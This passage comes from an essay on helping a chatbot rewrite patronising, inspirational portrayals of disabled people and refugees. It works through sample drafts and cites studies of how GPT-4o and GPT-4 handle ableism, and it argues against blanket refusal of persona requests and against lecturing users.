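The chatbot can't write a good version from the information it has. It should ask what Colin did to earn the promotion and whether he wants the post to mention that he is blind. If the manager is in a hurry, "Congratulations to Colin Baird, who becomes finance manager on Monday" is a perfectly good post. With some answers, the chatbot could write this:

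> Congratulations to Colin Baird, who becomes finance manager on Monday and will run a team of six. Last year Colin noticed that we had been paying one supplier twice, and he got £41,000 back. He has also cut the month-end close from nine days to five.

Readers can understand why Colin got the job without knowing that he is blind. The photographs may be a problem for his screen reader, or he may dislike them for the same reasons other accountants do.

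If Colin wants the post to mention his blindness, it could include this sentence: "We replaced our expenses software in March, after Colin had told us four times that it didn't work with his screen reader." The manager may be uncomfortable publishing this, but it describes a real obstacle and credits Colin with reporting it and the firm with eventually fixing it.

### A charity appeal

The next draft is for a charity that works with refugees. The family and the charity are invented.

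> When Samira fled her home, she lost everything except hope. Today she greets every visitor to her tent with a smile, and her children's laughter reminds us what really matters. Their resilience is humbling. Just £20 can help families like hers keep dreaming.

A donor can't tell from this passage whether Samira fled a war or a flood, or what the £20 would pay for other than dreaming. She does nothing in the camp except smile, and her children's laughter is there to teach the donor a lesson.

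A harm statement could focus on the clause "she lost everything except hope", which leaves out who drove Samira from her home and what she needs now. This omission affects Samira and refugees who are too angry or tired to smile at visitors. The harm could be more serious than in Colin's case, because refugees depend on donors, voters and officials who may know them only through such stories. But the appeal could also do some good, since in experiments by Bashardoust and colleagues, imagining a refugee's journey made people say they would do more to help.

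After talking to Samira, the charity could publish this instead:

> Samira (not her real name) sold vegetables in a town in Darfur until militiamen burned the market in 2023. She and her three children now live in a camp in eastern Chad. Their part of the camp has four working taps for about 3,000 people, and Samira spends most mornings in the queue. We promised a second water point by January but ran out of money halfway through. Samira has raised this with our staff more than once. £20 pays for a metre of pipe.

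Samira is neither noble nor especially accomplished here. She has a reasonable complaint, and the donor can help with it.

Details can also put the person described at risk. HIAS advises charities to get separate consent for a refugee's story and image, to hide the identity of anyone still in danger, and to seek the person's final approval. It also warns that officials may discredit an asylum claim if a published story differs from what the applicant told them. If a model invented a plausible date or quotation for Samira, it could harm her far more than the word "resilience" would.

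HIAS also tells writers to remain impartial about the causes of displacement, which makes it harder to say what caused the hardship. A charity with staff near the fighting may have good reason not to name an armed group. It can still say that there was a war and that someone burned the market.

The rewritten appeal might raise less money. *Charity Representations of Distant Others* (2024) criticizes academics for rarely taking charities' financial pressures seriously. The charity could send each version to half of its mailing list and compare the donations. If the smiling version raised twice as much, Samira might well prefer it for the money, so the charity should ask her.

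### When the praise should stay

When a woman asks for help with an essay about how she "battled" back from a stroke, the chatbot should keep her verb. The Geneva office notes that many people find war metaphors inappropriate for illness, and the National Center on Disability and Journalism considers "battle" widely accepted but potentially offensive, but neither is a good reason to change how she describes her own life. The chatbot can correct her spelling and ask what she did in rehabilitation, since details would improve any essay. It shouldn't add a lesson about the human spirit.

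The UN's communications guidelines include a photograph of Ehsan Al Khalili, a blind man who teaches music at a refugee camp in Jordan. They quote him as saying that when people see him teach, they understand that "I'm not defined by my disability". This is his own account of his work, though a strict editor might read it as an overcoming narrative.

A request for an inspiring tone is harder to handle because the client is usually writing about someone else. Suppose a conference organizer wants an inspiring biography of a deaf campaigner. The chatbot could describe how she collected passengers' complaints for two years until a bus company restored its night service. That may inspire readers to try something similar in their own town, which is better than making them grateful that they can hear. If the organizer still wants "despite her deafness", the chatbot can explain the problem in a sentence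 and suggest asking the campaigner, who should have the final say over her own biography.

Writers need less caution when a person has shown real courage. If a newspaper reports that a wheelchair user went into a canal to save a drowning child, a summary can call him brave, as it would anyone else. The Geneva office's advice against the word is too broad for this case. AP's objection to clichés is easier to apply, because the writer can describe the rescue and let readers draw the conclusion. If a witness called him brave, the summary should leave the quotation unchanged.

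### Overcorrection

Writers can easily replace an inspiring portrayal with a miserable one. Portraying Colin as the exhausted victim of his expenses software would be no fairer to him. Misery can also put readers off. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation advises against comparing modern poverty with the world of Dickens, because research shows that such comparisons make people stop paying attention and conclude that things can't really be that bad.

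Another mistake is to leave the disability out. AP's rule about relevance could encourage this if a model applied it to everything. The Geneva office warns against making disability invisible, and the UN's communications guidelines recommend including disabled people in stories about any subject, in ordinary roles such as parent or factory worker. By that standard, the Phillies fan might be worth including.

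Whether and how to mention a disability depends on the kind of text. In a short news report, "who has paraplegia" makes readers wonder why the reporter mentioned it. A novel has room to show a woman parking her wheelchair at the end of the row and then shouting at the umpire for the rest of the chapter, without making the scene about her disability.

A chatbot can also correct the passage and then lecture the user about it. A manager who asked for a post doesn't need three paragraphs on ableism, and a disabled user probably needs them even less. Participants in the study by Smith and colleagues wanted several possible corrections and an acknowledgement that judgments about ableism are subjective. A chatbot could often just write the better version and add a sentence about any change the user might miss.

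### Tests of corrections and instructions

Smith and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a model can improve such passages. Disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's annotations of ableist stories 72.3% of the time, averaged across the phrases it identified, its explanations and its corrections. They agreed just as often with annotations based on disabled people's comments. Those annotations scored slightly higher than GPT-4o's for identifying ableist phrases in six of the seven disability groups, while GPT-4o's scored higher for corrections in six of the seven.

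One story credited Emma, an autistic software engineer, with "exceptional focus and pattern-recognition skills". GPT-4o changed this to "keen focus and problem-solving skills", which is less of an autism cliché but still praises her traits without describing anything she did. In another sentence, impressed colleagues gathered to learn from Emma. A correction based on disabled people's comments had her offer to teach them, which gives her something to do. But it also said her colleagues were happy that she "was able to fix the problem", which could suggest that they had doubted her.

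The study can't show how often GPT-4o would object to a good story, because the researchers chose ableist stories and told GPT-4o to highlight every ableist phrase. A company that wants to use such a tool should also test it on harmless passages, such as the Joan Petrie profile with the broken lift.

Adding more guidance to the prompt, such as a whole style guide, may not help. Smith and colleagues first gave GPT-4o a collection of anti-ableism material, but found the results inconsistent and overly critical, so they switched to two plain prompts. They don't give figures for this comparison.

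Some compliments can't be repaired. Smith and colleagues discuss the remark "It's so inspiring that you can make your own coffee". Any correction that keeps the compliment also tends to keep the assumption that making coffee is an achievement, so the best edit is to delete the remark.

An older paper, Kate Glazko and colleagues' *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), tested whether instructions could change a model's decisions. GPT-4 compared a résumé with each of six versions that added disability-related honours and activities, including an award and a scholarship. The versions covered different disabilities, and GPT-4 made each comparison ten times. It preferred the résumé with the extra honours only about a quarter of the time, although they should have been an advantage.

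The researchers then customized GPT-4 with instructions to avoid ableism and follow principles of disability justice. The customized model ranked the résumé with the honours higher in 37 of 60 comparisons. But the version that mentioned depression still ranked higher in only two of its ten comparisons, the same as before, and the one that mentioned autism did so in only three.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result is mainly evidence that instructions can help more in some cases than in others. It also concerns rankings, not prose. A model could rank a disabled candidate higher because it gave weight to the award or to how good hiring the candidate would look, and a reader couldn't tell which from the ranking alone.

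The five questions could also be given to a model as instructions. A fair test would compare them with a simple instruction to avoid stereotypes, and have people from the groups being written about judge the results. It should also count how often each instruction leads the model to leave out the disability.

### Declining to write as a member of a group

A more drastic proposal is for models to decline requests to speak as a demographic persona, such as "a Black woman" or "a blind man". Its supporting argument is that such a request specifies only an identity, so the model can answer only with generalizations about the group. This argument is strongest when the output would replace real people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson urge caution about using models in place of research participants whose identity matters to the study. For example, a designer who tests a banking app on ten invented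 blind customers hasn't learned what any real blind customer thinks of it.

But a general refusal would also stop a blind novelist from getting help with a blind character, and a teacher from getting help with a role-play. It would make it harder for researchers to audit the models. If a model refused only for marked groups, it would still write stories about "a man" but none about "a blind man", and blind characters would become even rarer.

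Refusal also did little for the answers that remained in Cheng's study, where "resilience" still marked Black people.

Asking for more information would usually work better. Before writing about a blind man, a chatbot could ask the novelist what the character does for a living, whom he has fallen out with and what he wants in the first scene. If the user has no preference, the chatbot can make up details and let the user change them. It can tell the designer that invented customers can't replace blind testers, then help write an advertisement to recruit some.
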